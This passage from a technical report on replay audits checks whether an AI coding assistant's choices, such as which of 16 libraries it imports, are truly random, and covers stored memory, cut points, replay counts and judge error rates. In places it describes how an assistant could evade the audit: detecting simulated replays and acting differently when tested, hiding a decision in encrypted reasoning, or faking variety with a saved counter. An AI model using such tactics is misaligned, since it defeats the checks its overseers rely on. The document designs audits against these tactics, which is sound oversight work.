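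An agent also has an advantage over the judge because it can test its surroundings, while the judge can only read finished runs. For example, the agent could save a random word to an online service and then retrieve it. A simulator with read-only access can't store the word there, so it has to invent a response consistent with the earlier save. The agent could also check the clock before and after a long calculation. The judge, however, can compare two versions side by side, which the agent can't do. Because of these differences, the judge's score doesn't measure how well the agent would do.

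Ahlqvist and colleagues wrote instructions for a detector in a position closer to the agent's. It reads a coding conversation and the next tool result, then rates how likely the result is to be real. Such a detector could find weak points in a simulator, but it still can't run its own tests.

An agent could defeat an audit even if it sometimes failed to recognise the simulation. Suppose the assistant always picks library 7 in production, but draws evenly from the 16 libraries when it recognises a simulation. If it recognises 95% of replays, library 7 would appear in 0.95/16 + 0.05, or about 11%, of them, which is within the 12.5% limit.

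Simulated results can't affect the first action after the cut point, because the assistant takes it before seeing any. Every later input contains text written for the test, so it is a test input. An auditor can estimate how much the simulation matters with the same kind of comparison used for redacted inputs, by taking a logged search query and replaying the next step both with the logged results and with results written by a simulator without access to them.

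## Conversation history, memory and other carried state

Many products carry information from one call to the next, even when the model itself is stateless. A coding assistant may receive the whole conversation, its own notes from last week, or a summary of a session that grew too long. Whether this disrupts a replay depends on where the information is stored.

### State inside and outside the input

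Earlier messages, retrieved notes and summaries of older messages are often part of the model's input. This state doesn't interfere with the audit if the log contains it in full, because an exact replay then includes it too.

Other state sits outside the request. A provider's server may hold the earlier conversation or reasoning that the user never sees, and an agent may have saved notes or files. Let r be the request that the application sends and Z the state stored elsewhere. The serving system builds the model's input from both:

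x = a(r, Z).

The model remains stateless, because its answer is still Y = f(W, x, s, U). But the deployed system is stateful, because a call may save something that changes the state from Z to Z′ for the next call. If an auditor logged only the request r and sends it again later, the model receives a(r, Z′), which may differ from the original input x. To replay x, the auditor has to log it directly or restore Z.

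If a developer keeps training the model on its conversations, the weights W change during use, so the model itself is no longer stateless. To replay a logged input, the auditor needs the weights that were in use when that input was logged, as after any other update.

### What current services keep

OpenAI describes each text request as "independent and stateless", but it offers two ways to keep conversation history on its servers. A developer can pass the identifier of the previous response or attach each request to a lasting conversation object. Stored responses expire after 30 days by default, while conversation objects have no such limit.

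Google's Interactions API stores requests by default, for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the free tier. A new request can refer to an earlier one, but this brings back only the inputs and outputs, so the developer must send the tools, system instruction and sampling settings again. A replay that omits them gives the model different instructions and possibly a different temperature. Both companies let developers turn storage off and send the full history themselves.

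Anthropic has memory features of both kinds. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the files stay in the developer's storage. The service adds an instruction to the system prompt for the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else, and the contents come back as tool results. *Using agent memory* describes stores that Anthropic hosts. Each session starts fresh, but the agent can read and write an attached store as a folder of files that persist after the session. In both cases, the record of the run shows what the agent read, but not the files it left unopened, which a replay might open.

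Consumer products also carry memory between tasks. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, the company's chat product and its Cowork agent share one memory. A library the assistant picked during a Cowork task could therefore influence a later chat.

### Hidden reasoning and encrypted summaries

The auditor cannot read some of the carried state. From GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI's models by default receive any available reasoning from earlier turns, but OpenAI does not show developers the text of that reasoning. Anthropic returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form, in a thinking block that the application sends back unchanged. OpenAI can also compress a long conversation into an encrypted item that carries "key prior state and reasoning".

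An exact replay only has to send these items back, so the auditor doesn't need to read them. But the providers restrict their reuse. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on recent models a thinking block is tied to the system prompt, tools and messages before it. If any of these change, the request may fail or the service may drop the block. For Claude Fable 5.2 and some other models, a block also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, and elsewhere the service drops it without an error. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI removes reasoning if the developer edits the preceding history or changes the user identifier sent with the request.

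Suppose the assistant chose library 7 of 16 in its reasoning, but its visible reply said only that it would write the export next. On the following turn, it reads that reasoning and always imports library 7. When an outside auditor replays that turn from another account, the service drops the reasoning. The assistant then picks uniformly from the 16 libraries, so the match rate falls from 1 to 1/16.

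Both providers report dropped reasoning in a field called `input_transformations`. The auditor should compare the field's value in each replay with its value in the production call and reject any replay where the two differ.

Redaction causes the same problem. Anthropic tells developers who remove secrets or personal data from a history to remove every later thinking block too. A redacted conversation may therefore be missing the assistant's plans, which is another reason to replay the raw inputs inside the privacy boundary.

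### Where to cut a conversation

Suppose the assistant wrote a plan to use library 7 and then wrote the code. If the auditor cuts the record after the plan, the plan is part of the input and every replay imports library 7. The match rate is 1 even if the assistant picked library 7 at random when it wrote the plan. The auditor must therefore cut the record before the plan.

A script can search the assistant's output for the first mention of the library and cut at the start of the answer that contains it, before any reasoning. A cut just before the library's name in the import line would be too late if the assistant had already chosen the library in its reasoning. The auditor should count only the replays, because the logged answer determines where the cut falls.

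If the library's name first appears in a user's message, the model may never have had a free choice. But a user who writes "library 7 sounds good" may be replying to the assistant's suggestion, in which case the right place to cut the conversation is before that suggestion.

The script can't search hidden reasoning or encrypted summaries. If the assistant may have decided there, the safest place to cut the conversation is right after the user's first request for the program. However, the user's later messages were replies to the original answers, so a message like "Yes, take the second option" may make no sense after a different answer. The auditor can stop if the model names a library straight away in the replay. Otherwise, someone has to write new user messages, and every input that contains them is a test input.

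### Randomness within a history and across conversations

The cut point also determines which randomness the audit measures. Randomness given the history is how much the library varies when everything before the cut stays the same. Randomness over whole conversations is how much it would vary if the same opening message began many conversations, each free to develop differently. For an opening message m and possible histories h up to the cut,

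Pr(library 7 | m) = the sum over all h of Pr(h | m) · Pr(library 7 | h).

Every Pr(library 7 | h) can be 0 or 1 while the sum is 1/16. This happens when the assistant draws a library uniformly at random in its plan and the histories include that plan. The assistants in the second and third rows of the table produce the same late replays but never draw at random.

| Behaviour of the coding assistant | Match rate, cut after the plan | Match rate, cut before the plan | Match rate between different customers' requests |
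|---|---|---|---|
| Draws evenly when it writes the plan | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Computes the library from the customer's first message | 1 | 1 | about 1/16 |
| Always plans to use library 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An auditor who gets the same result on every replay therefore can't excuse it by assuming that the assistant made a random choice earlier. The results must vary when the auditor replays from some earlier point.

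Users can also add variety to conversations. Suppose the assistant always suggests libraries 3 and 7, and users pick each half the time. Whole conversations then show 1 bit of entropy, but none of it comes from the assistant. To measure the assistant's share, the auditor can treat user messages like the tool results in an agent run and add up only the entropy of the assistant's outputs.

### A choice drawn once and saved

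With memory, a random draw can still affect the assistant's outputs weeks later. Suppose the assistant starts a project for a customer and draws library 7 uniformly at random from the 16 libraries. It saves a note that the project uses library 7, then reads the note in each later conversation and imports the same library. Replays of those later conversations have a match rate of 1, although the original draw had 4 bits of min-entropy.

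Whether this breaks the entropy requirement depends on its wording. A rule that "no library may have a probability above 1/8" doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't say whether the note counts as given. A developer could choose either of these rules:

- *Per call:* on every call, given the complete input including anything from memory, no library may have a probability above 1/8.
- *Per draw:* when the assistant first chooses a library for a project, given its complete input at that moment, no library may have a probability above 1/8. The assistant may reuse the result within that project.

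| Behaviour of the coding assistant | Per-call rule | Per-draw rule |
|---|---|---|
| Draws evenly in every conversation | obeys | obeys |
| Draws evenly once for each project, then reuses the result | breaks | obeys |
| Always picks library 7 and saves it | breaks | breaks |
| Draws evenly each time until it gets library 7, then saves it | breaks after saving | obeys |

The per-draw rule suits most software better. A project that used a different library for every script would be hard to maintain, so once it uses library 7, the other fifteen are no longer equally acceptable.

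The drawback is weaker protection within a project, because a single draw decides the library for every program, much as a single draw decides the answer for every user who gets the same cached response. A developer who can't accept this needs the per-call rule or a limit on how long the assistant may reuse a result. The rule should also limit how widely the assistant may reuse a result, because a thousand customers could share a single memory.

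The last row of the table reveals a loophole in the per-draw rule. The assistant draws evenly each time but saves the result only when it happens to be library 7. After n conversations, the probability that the project is stuck with library 7 is

1 − (15/16)ⁿ,

which is about 72% after 20 conversations and 96% after 50. Every draw was fair, but the decision to save was not. The rule should therefore add that whether the assistant saves a result must not depend on which library it drew. The auditor can check this in the production log by comparing how often the assistant saved each library after drawing it.

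To test the original draw, the auditor has to find the conversation where it happened. Anthropic's memory stores help because they keep a version for every change and record which session each of the agent's writes came from. The auditor can trace the note to its session, cut the log before the assistant first mentioned the library, and replay from there. If that session's log is gone, replays of later conversations can't show whether the draw was random.

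Notes can also change between sessions. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a background job in which Claude reads a memory store and past transcripts, then writes a new store with duplicates merged and contradictions resolved. If library 3 appears in one note and library 7 in another, this job may determine which one is kept. The job needs its own log and replays. It leaves the original store unchanged, so an auditor can run it again on the same notes if the developer has kept them.

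### Restoring a snapshot before each replay

A replay that reads only logged text doesn't need the memory store. If the auditor wants the assistant to continue past the cut, or if the serving system adds stored information to the input, the state has to match production:

1. Save a snapshot of everything the call can read, including the conversation, the memory and any files.
2. Restore the snapshot and replay the call with fresh random numbers.
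3. Record the answer and anything the call tried to save, then discard the changed state.
4. Repeat from the second step.

If the carried state isn't restored before each replay, one replay can influence the next. For example, if the first replay draws library 12 and saves the choice in a note, the later replays read the note and pick library 12 too, which causes a false alarm.

Leftover state can also hide a violation, as new request numbers can. If the assistant keeps a counter in memory and takes the next library on the list each time, its choices will look varied unless the auditor restores the counter before each replay.

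Cryptographers use a similar test to detect sabotaged software. In an algorithm substitution attack, an attacker replaces part of a cryptographic program with a version that leaks secrets through values that should be random. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks* (Hodges and Stebila, 2021) studies a detector that can reset the program to any earlier state without seeing its contents. Such resets can happen when someone clones a virtual machine and runs it repeatedly from the same point.

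Three published attacks that keep state become easy to detect this way. For an attack on digital signatures, the detector requests a signature, resets the program to its blank starting state and requests another for the same message. The two signatures are identical, which would rarely happen with an honest program. For a second signature attack and one on key exchange, the detector takes two outputs, returns to the state after the first and takes a third, which matches the second. The second signature attack had been shown to withstand resets to the blank state, but it fails when the detector can return to a later one.

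An audit that empties the memory before every replay is like the weaker, blank reset. The assistant could draw evenly when its memory is empty and compute all later libraries from its notes, so the auditor has to restore the notes it actually had. The detector cannot read the state, which is encouraging for audits that involve encrypted reasoning, because the auditor can restore that reasoning but not read it. A single match proves little in this audit, because two even draws from 16 libraries match one time in 16, whereas honest signatures almost never repeat. Hodges and Stebila also prove that no outside test of this kind can detect certain biases.

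### Snapshots on current services

With OpenAI's stored responses, an auditor can start all twenty replays from the same earlier response, and each becomes a separate branch. A conversation object is less suitable because it keeps the items from every response attached to it, so the second replay's history would include the first replay's answer. To avoid this, the auditor can copy the original items into a new conversation for each replay, or turn storage off and send the full history each time.

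Anthropic's memory stores have no restore command, so a developer goes back to an earlier version by retrieving its text and writing it into the store again. Doing this in the customer's live store would be a mistake, because sessions that share a store see each other's changes. A replay that saved library 12 there could change the customer's next program.

The auditor can instead build a new store from the old versions for each replay and delete it afterwards. The copy needs the same name, description, instructions and access setting as the original, because the service puts these in the system prompt. Attaching the copy as read-only would block unwanted writes, but an assistant that had write access in production could then recognize the replay from the changed system prompt or from its failed attempts to save a note.

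The service may delete old versions after 30 days, although it always keeps recent versions of notes that still exist. A developer who wants to audit conversations two months later has to export the versions within those 30 days.

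## How many replays each input needs

An audit that sends each logged input only once cannot measure randomness, no matter how many inputs it covers. Garg, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2023) prove a result that explains why in *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples*. The result concerns sources that draw from the same k options, each with its own probabilities. Each request to the coding assistant can be treated as one such source.

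### One answer per input

The proof compares two collections of k/2 sources. In the first, each source always returns one option that no other source uses. In the second, each source picks with equal probability between two options that no other source uses.

With 16 libraries, this means eight requests. One assistant has a fixed library for each request. The other has two libraries for each request and chooses between them by coin toss. If the auditor collects one answer per request, both assistants produce eight different libraries, each appearing once. An auditor who doesn't know which libraries go with which request can't tell the assistants apart. Garg and colleagues conclude that with one draw from each of at most k/2 sources, no test can reliably distinguish a uniform average distribution from one at a total variation distance of at least 1/4 from uniform.

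When each request is answered a second time, however, the fixed assistant repeats its first answer on all eight, while the coin-tossing assistant does so with probability 1/256.

With two draws per source and k options, a test needs on the order of √k/ε² + 1/ε⁴ sources to distinguish a uniform average from one at distance ε. When k is large, that can be far fewer sources than options, but the tester must track which draws came from the same source. Garg and colleagues prove that there is a constant ρ such that, with two draws from each of ρk sources, no test that pools all the draws can reliably detect a distance of 0.01. An auditor who combines all the replays into one tally therefore loses information the audit needs.

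Their test examines the average distribution, whereas a replay audit must measure the spread within each input. An assistant that computes the library from the length of the request can have a uniform average and so pass their test. Their estimator is still useful, because it counts matches within each source as well as between sources, and the audit can use the within-source count alone.

### Two replays per input

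Replay input t twice, and let Yₜ be 1 if the two answers fall in the same choice class and 0 otherwise. The expected value of Yₜ is Mₜ, the match rate for that input. The average over n inputs,

Ȳ = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ)/n,

is therefore an unbiased estimate of their average match rate. If the auditor picked the inputs at random, it is also an unbiased estimate of M̄, the average match rate over all traffic. Its standard error is √(M̄(1 − M̄)/n). For an even draw from 16 libraries and 1,000 inputs, the auditor should expect about 62 matches, give or take 8.

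Too few matches would also be a warning. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) notes that the uniform distribution has the lowest match rate of any distribution on the same options. With 16 libraries, independent draws therefore cannot have a match rate below 1/16. If only 20 of 1,000 pairs match, the draws are probably not independent, and the auditor should look for a cause such as a counter that steps through the libraries.

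Some free choices have so many options that an honest model almost never repeats itself. A script that processes 12 unrelated files, for example, can take them in about 479 million orders. If n pairs contain no match, the largest average match rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − M̄)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives M̄ ≈ 3/n.

If 1,000 pairs contain no match, the average match rate M̄ is at most about 0.3%. An input with a fixed order has a match rate of 1, so at most about 0.3% of inputs can have a fixed order. The bound doesn't help with the choice of library, because even an honest assistant would produce dozens of matches there.

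### When 1% of inputs get a fixed library

Suppose the assistant draws evenly from the 16 libraries on 99% of inputs but always picks library 7 on the remaining 1%. The average match rate is then 0.99/16 + 0.01 = 0.0719, compared with 0.0625 for an assistant that always draws evenly. The auditor wants a false-alarm rate of 5% and a 95% chance of detecting the violation. Both figures correspond to 1.645 standard deviations of a normal distribution, so the number of pairs needed is

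n = [1.645 · (√(0.0625 · 0.9375) + √(0.0719 · 0.9281)) / 0.009375]² ≈ 7,700.

That means 7,700 inputs and 15,400 calls. The audit needs this many because matches also occur without a violation, which makes the extra matches from a violation hard to detect. An honest assistant would produce about 481 matches in 7,700 pairs, with a standard deviation of 21, and the violation adds only about 72.

Five replays per input work much better if the auditor flags an input only when all five answers agree. With an even draw, the other four answers each match the first with probability 1/16, so all five agree with probability 1/65,536. An input with a fixed library is always flagged, so the audit succeeds if the sample contains at least one. If 1% of inputs are affected, a sample of 298 inputs, or 1,490 calls, misses them all with probability 0.99²⁹⁸, or about 5%. The chance that an honest assistant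 triggers any flag is about 298/65,536, or 0.5%.

Each extra replay makes a false flag 16 times less likely, and the audit still flags every fixed input. The table gives the approximate number of inputs needed for 95% detection with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

| Replays per input | Flagged inputs that trigger an alarm | Inputs | Calls | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 517 | 7,700 | 15,400 | 5% |
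| 3 | 8 | 950 | 2,850 | 3.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 465 | 1,860 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 1 | 298 | 1,490 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 1 | 299 | 1,794 | 0.03% |

The auditor can save more than half of these calls by stopping work on an input once two of its replays differ, because the five can then no longer all agree. An honest input then takes 2 + 1/16 + 1/256 + 1/4,096 calls on average, or about 2.07. The audit of 298 inputs needs about 620 calls instead of 1,490 and reaches the same verdict.

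With early stopping, a sixth replay takes almost no extra compute, and it can prevent false alarms. The 0.5% false-alarm rate for five replays assumes the assistant draws evenly from all 16 libraries, but the 1/8 rule also allows it to draw evenly from only eight. In that case, five answers all agree with probability 1/4,096, which gives a false-alarm rate of 7% over 298 inputs. Six replays lower that rate to 0.9%.

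### Partial bias

Requiring all replays to agree works badly if the assistant favours a library without always picking it. Suppose that on the affected 1% of inputs it picks library 7 half the time and otherwise draws evenly from the other fifteen. The chance that five replays of an affected input all return library 7 is then only 1 in 32.

The auditor can instead replay each input 20 times and flag it if any library appears at least nine times. This happens on about one in 48,000 inputs if the draw is even, and on 75% of affected inputs. An audit of 400 inputs, or 8,000 calls, has a 95% chance of detecting the bias and about a 0.8% chance of a false alarm. With two replays per input, the same audit would need about 154,000 inputs.

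The rule allows an assistant to draw evenly from eight libraries, and the cut-off of nine is too low for that case. Raising it to 11 keeps the false-alarm rate below 5%, but catches fewer of the affected inputs. The audit then needs about 730 inputs and 14,500 calls.

An auditor who doesn't know what kind of bias to expect could combine the two methods by running a unanimous-answer check on many inputs and replaying each input in a smaller random sample 20 times. The two checks would have to share the 5% false-alarm rate.

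### More inputs or more replays

The best number of replays for estimating the average match rate can differ from the best number for detecting a violation. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) works out a similar trade-off for tests of models that grade other models' answers. With a fixed number of calls, testing more items reduces error from differences between items, while repeating each item more often reduces part of the random noise. Another part of the noise depends only on the total number of calls.

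For a replay audit, the estimate should use every pair of replays of the same input. Five replays make ten pairs. In the example with 1% fixed inputs, the variance of the estimate with k replays per input is approximately

[0.0087 · k + 0.116/(k − 1)] / (total number of calls).

The first term comes from the difference between fixed and honest inputs, and the second from chance matches. The bracket equals 0.133 for two replays per input, 0.073 for five and 0.180 for twenty. Five is the best choice, and twenty is worse than two because it leaves too few inputs in the sample.

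Even with five replays per input, the average match rate is poor at detecting a few fixed inputs. It needs about 1,200 inputs to detect the 1% violation, four times as many as the unanimous-answer check, because it counts every chance match between two of the five answers.

*Near-optimal algorithms for private estimation and sequential testing of collision probability* (Busa-Fekete and Syed, 2025) compares the all-pairs method with summing the squares of the observed frequencies, which had larger errors in the paper's simulations. Summing the squares counts each answer as matching itself, which raises the expected result from M to M + (1 − M)/k. For 20 replays of an even draw from 16 libraries, it gives 0.109 on average instead of 0.0625.

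### Certifying a single input

A small audit can show that few inputs have fixed answers, but it takes many more replays to show that one particular input obeys the 1/8 rule. Suppose the auditor replays the input k times and certifies it if no library appears more than c times. The audit can go wrong in two ways:

- **It certifies an input that breaks the rule.** If some library has a probability above 1/8, it must appear no more than c times by luck. The auditor wants this to happen at most 5% of the time.
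- **It rejects an input with an even draw.** Any of the 16 libraries could exceed c by luck. To keep the total chance at 5%, each library may do so with a probability of only 0.05/16, or about 0.3%, which corresponds to 2.73 standard deviations.

Both requirements together give

k = [(1.645 · √(1/8 · 7/8) + 2.73 · √(1/16 · 15/16)) / (1/8 − 1/16)]² ≈ 370.

This calculation uses the normal approximation, which slightly underestimates the number of replays needed. Under the exact binomial distribution, 370 replays with a cut-off of 35 would reject an honest input nearly 10% of the time. With 403 replays and a cut-off of 39, both error rates are below 5%.

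Certifying 298 inputs separately would take about 120,000 calls, so it makes sense to certify only inputs where a single biased choice would matter a great deal, or to read the token probabilities where possible.

The match rate doesn't help much here. It is 1/16 for an even draw and can be as low as 1/15 when one library has a probability of 1/8, a difference of only 1/240.

An auditor can use Busa-Fekete and Syed's sequential test to check the match rate on one input without choosing the number of replays in advance. The test compares all pairs of answers after each new one and stops when the observed match rate is too far from the expected rate. The permitted gap shrinks as answers accumulate, which is done so that the repeated checks don't inflate the false-alarm rate. Detecting a difference of ε takes a number of answers that grows roughly as 1/ε², regardless of the number of options.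 Estimating Shannon entropy, by contrast, takes at least on the order of k/log k answers for k options.

The test is conservative with small samples. With its published constants and a 5% false-alarm rate, it would need about 70 replays to reject an assistant that always picks library 7. The unanimous-answer check needs only five because it is designed to detect that specific behaviour.

### Correcting for many tests

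An honest assistant will look biased on some inputs if the auditor checks enough of them. Suppose the assistant picks each of the 16 libraries with equal probability, and the auditor replays each of 1,000 inputs 20 times. On about a hundred of those inputs, some library will appear in at least five of the 20 replays, which is at least 25% and twice the limit of 1/8.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. With 1,000 inputs and 16 libraries there are 16,000 comparisons, so each is allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.05/16,000, or about 3 in a million. A library must then appear at least nine times in 20 replays to count as evidence against an even draw, compared with six times if only one input were tested.

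A higher cut-off misses weaker biases. The auditor can recover some of them by using the first 20 replays only to pick suspicious inputs, then testing those inputs with new replays. The correction for the second test needs to cover only the inputs picked, perhaps a hundred instead of a thousand. Including the first replays in the second test would make it invalid, because the auditor picked the inputs for their unusual results in those replays.

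### Errors in sorting answers into choice classes

All these calculations assume that the auditor sorts the answers correctly, which is harder to ensure when a human or model has to judge them.

Let s be the probability that the judge recognises a true match, called its *sensitivity*, and t the probability that it recognises a true difference, called its *specificity*. If the true match rate is c, the judge reports a match rate of

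m = s · c + (1 − t)(1 − c).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the inverse, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which in this notation is

c = (m + t − 1)/(s + t − 1).

The correction for cached answers is a special case, with a sensitivity of 1 and a false-match rate equal to the cache's hit rate.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides realistic values for sensitivity and specificity. The study used 164 labelled pairs of comments on scientific papers to test how well GPT-5.4 could judge whether two comments were similar. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (a specificity of 0.968).

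If a judge with those error rates sorted the assistant's answers, an even draw from 16 libraries would appear to have a match rate of 0.084 instead of 0.0625. That increase of 0.022 is more than twice the effect of the 1% violation, so without a correction, an audit based on pairs would almost certainly wrongly flag an assistant that draws evenly.

The correction needs accurate values for s and t. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the standard error of the specificity is about 0.018, which causes an error of about 0.020 in the corrected match rate, again twice the effect the auditor is looking for. Reducing the standard error of the specificity to 0.0025 would take about 4,900 labelled dissimilar pairs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes an adaptive way to divide the labelling between the two kinds of pair, which shortens the confidence interval.

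As the judge gets weaker, the denominator s + t − 1 approaches zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate then becomes unstable and its confidence interval can widen sharply. This could be a problem for open-ended answers. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), two trained classifiers agreed with people only 78% and 79% of the time on whether two answers meant the same thing, and the older models GPT-4o and o1-mini did worse.

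The correction also assumes that the labelled pairs resemble those in the audit. Two answers to the same input share much of their wording even when they reflect different choices, so they are probably harder to tell apart than answers to different inputs. The auditor should therefore replay inputs from the traffic under audit and label pairs of answers to the same input.

Requiring several answers to agree reduces the effect of false matches. Suppose the judge compares each of the last four replays with the first, and that its mistakes are independent and occur at the GPT-5.4 error rates. An honest input then gets four reported matches with probability 0.084⁴, or about one in 20,000. But the judge also misses some true matches, so it flags only 0.871⁴, or 58%, of the fixed inputs. The audit therefore needs about 520 inputs instead of 298, which raises its false-alarm rate to about 2.6%.

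The judge's mistakes may not be independent, however. If the judge can't distinguish two approaches to a problem, it may make the same mistake on every replay of that input. Since few inputs should be flagged when the assistant answers honestly, a person can read all the flagged answers before the auditor accuses the assistant.

Wrongly separating equivalent answers is harder to detect than wrongly grouping different ones. *Functional Entropy* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort programs into groups that should behave identically, then ran the programs to check the groups. Purity was above 93%, so Gemini rarely put programs with different behaviour together. But this check cannot detect the opposite mistake, because two programs that agree on every test might still differ on some other input. In a replay audit, splitting equivalent answers into several classes makes a fixed choice look random.

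A judge that misses matches also weakens the 3/n bound. With a known sensitivity s and no reported matches, the bound becomes about 3/(s · n). At a sensitivity of 0.2, 1,000 pairs without a reported match show only that the match rate is below about 1.5%. If nobody has measured the sensitivity, there is no bound. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model judges checking customer transactions, likewise explains that without independent human data, the true failure rate could be anything even though a judge reported no failures.

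### Rare inputs that the sample misses

More replays per input can't reveal a problem on inputs outside the sample. If the assistant always picks library 7 on one input in 10,000, a random sample needs about 30,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including such an input. Testing that sample with early stopping would take about 62,000 calls. A larger sample also gives more chances for a false flag. With five replays per input, an assistant that draws evenly would be falsely flagged at least once in 37% of such audits. The auditor would need at least eight replays per input to keep that rate below 5% for every assistant that obeys the 1/8 rule.

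An auditor who knows where a bias would be most useful to the assistant can replay fewer inputs. Suppose one request in 10,000 is affected, 1% of requests handle payments, and all the affected requests are among them. One payment request in 100 is then affected, so a random sample of 299 payment requests has a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. The auditor still needs to sample the remaining traffic, because the guess about payments could be wrong.

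An auditor could also extrapolate from a sample of inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each query produces an unwanted behaviour. They find that the highest probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of queries, which lets them forecast behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. The auditor would record the probability of library 7 for each input and measure how the maximum grows with the sample size. This might reveal a preference that strengthens gradually across inputs, but it would probably miss a rule that affects only one customer's requests.

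### NIST's restart test for random-number hardware

Cryptographers have a similar problem with hardware that generates random numbers. A device may produce a sequence that looks random but repeat it after every restart. Kelsey (2016), in *SP 800-90B Overview*, gives the example of repeated prime factors in RSA encryption keys. The security of such a key depends on keeping its prime factors secret, and anyone who finds two keys with one factor in common can easily work out the other factors.

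The US standards agency NIST therefore requires a restart test. *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues, 2018) specifies 1,000 restarts, with 1,000 consecutive samples after each. The tester arranges the results in a table with one row per restart, so each column contains the samples from the same position after every restart.

If the device repeats itself, every row can look random while every column contains the same value 1,000 times. In a replay audit, the equivalent table has one column for each request and one row for each round of replays. If an assistant computes the library from the request, the values vary along each row but stay the same down each column.

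The test estimates the min-entropy from the rows and from the columns. The device fails if either estimate is less than half the initial estimate, which comes from a long unbroken sequence and the developer's analysis. If it passes, its official min-entropy is the lowest of the three estimates.

Before that, the tester counts the most common value in every row and column and checks whether the highest count is too high for the claimed entropy. The standard limits the combined false-alarm rate of these 2,000 tests to 1% by giving each test a rate of 0.0005%, the same kind of correction as in an audit of many inputs.

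Hill and Jackson (2019), in *NIST Special Publication 800-90B Comments*, found a mistake in this check. The cut-off would be right for a value chosen in advance, but the tester counts whichever value turns out to be most common, so every value has a chance to exceed it. In simulations with 16 equally likely values, sound sources failed 6.5% of the time instead of 1%. With 256 values, 32.4% failed. For 16 values, the cut-off should have been 104 appearances in 1,000 instead of 99.

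An auditor can easily make the same mistake with libraries. If the assistant draws evenly, the chance that library 7 appears at least five times in 20 replays is about 0.7%, but the chance that at least one of the 16 libraries does so is about 10%. Hill and Jackson suggest either finding the correct cut-off by simulation or finding the most common value in the whole dataset and counting only that value in each row and column. The second method suits a hardware source that is biased toward one value throughout, but an assistant may be biased toward a different library for each request, so an auditor should simulate the cut-off.

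The NIST test collects a million samples, which is practical for most hardware but takes a lot of compute for a language model. It examines one device in detail, whereas a replay audit has to cover many different inputs and can often stop after replaying each one twice.

Even a million samples can't prove that a source is unpredictable. In *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation*, Barker, Kelsey and colleagues (2026) explain that a trustworthy entropy estimate requires knowing how the source works, and that statistics on its output can serve only as a sanity check. Replays have the same limitation. If the sampler's seeds follow a secret pattern, the outputs can vary across replays as they should while someone who knows the pattern predicts every one. The auditor therefore also has to inspect how the serving system generates its random numbers.

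## Checking that replays behave like production

An auditor who has replayed Monday's request twenty times has 21 answers to it, counting the one the user received. If the replays are faithful, all 21 are independent draws from the same distribution, so the logged answer should be statistically indistinguishable from the other 20. Comparing it with the replays requires no extra calls to the model. The comparison is valid only for inputs that the auditor picked without looking at the logged answers.

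### The logged answer as a control sample

The simplest comparison counts matches. Let pᵢ be the probability of library i in production and qᵢ its probability under replay. The logged answer matches a replay with probability

A = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ,

and two replays match each other with probability q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ². With faithful replays, pᵢ = qᵢ and the two rates agree. They come apart if, for example, the assistant draws evenly but the harness reuses one seed for all the replays. Every replay of an input then contains the same library, while the logged answer contains it only one time in 16.

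Ranking the answers uses more of the information in each one. The auditor gives every answer a numerical score and sorts all 21. If the logged answer is an ordinary draw, it is equally likely to land in any of the 21 positions, so over many inputs the logged answers' positions should be spread evenly.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea to check whether companies that sell access to an open model really serve it. The tester gets one answer to each prompt from the company and 100 from a trusted local copy. A replay audit likewise has one logged answer to each prompt and as many replays as the auditor can run.

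To score an answer, the test looks up how high each token stood in the local model's list of likely next tokens, takes the logarithm of that position, and averages over the answer. The company's answer then gets the rank

r = (number of local answers with a lower score + u · number with an equal score) / 100,

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. A Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the sorted ranks from all the prompts depart from an even spread.

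Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts from WildChat per trial and replaced a varying share of the company's answers with answers from an altered model. They measured how often the test detected the change, averaged over all shares from 0 to 100%. For three models with weights stored in four bits, the averages were 39%, 59% and 64%. For hidden instructions that disabled a model's safety training, they were 86% to 90%. For eight-bit weights, they were 5% to 13%, compared with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A check of this size could therefore miss a small mismatch between production and replay.

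An earlier paper shows what such a comparison ideally needs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a comparison of two samples, with several answers to each prompt from both sides. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures whether answers resemble each other more within each sample than between the two. If resemblance means falling in the same choice class, then for one input the statistic estimates

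(p₁ − q₁)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)² = (production match rate) + (replay match rate) − 2A.

This is zero only if every library has the same probability in production and under replay.

Long texts rarely match exactly, so Gao and colleagues got better results by counting the positions at which two answers had the same token. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the published weights. One service, Perplexity, seemed to give less varied answers. Its three printed continuations of a reference to a book of interviews all named the same publisher and year, while the original model's three differed.

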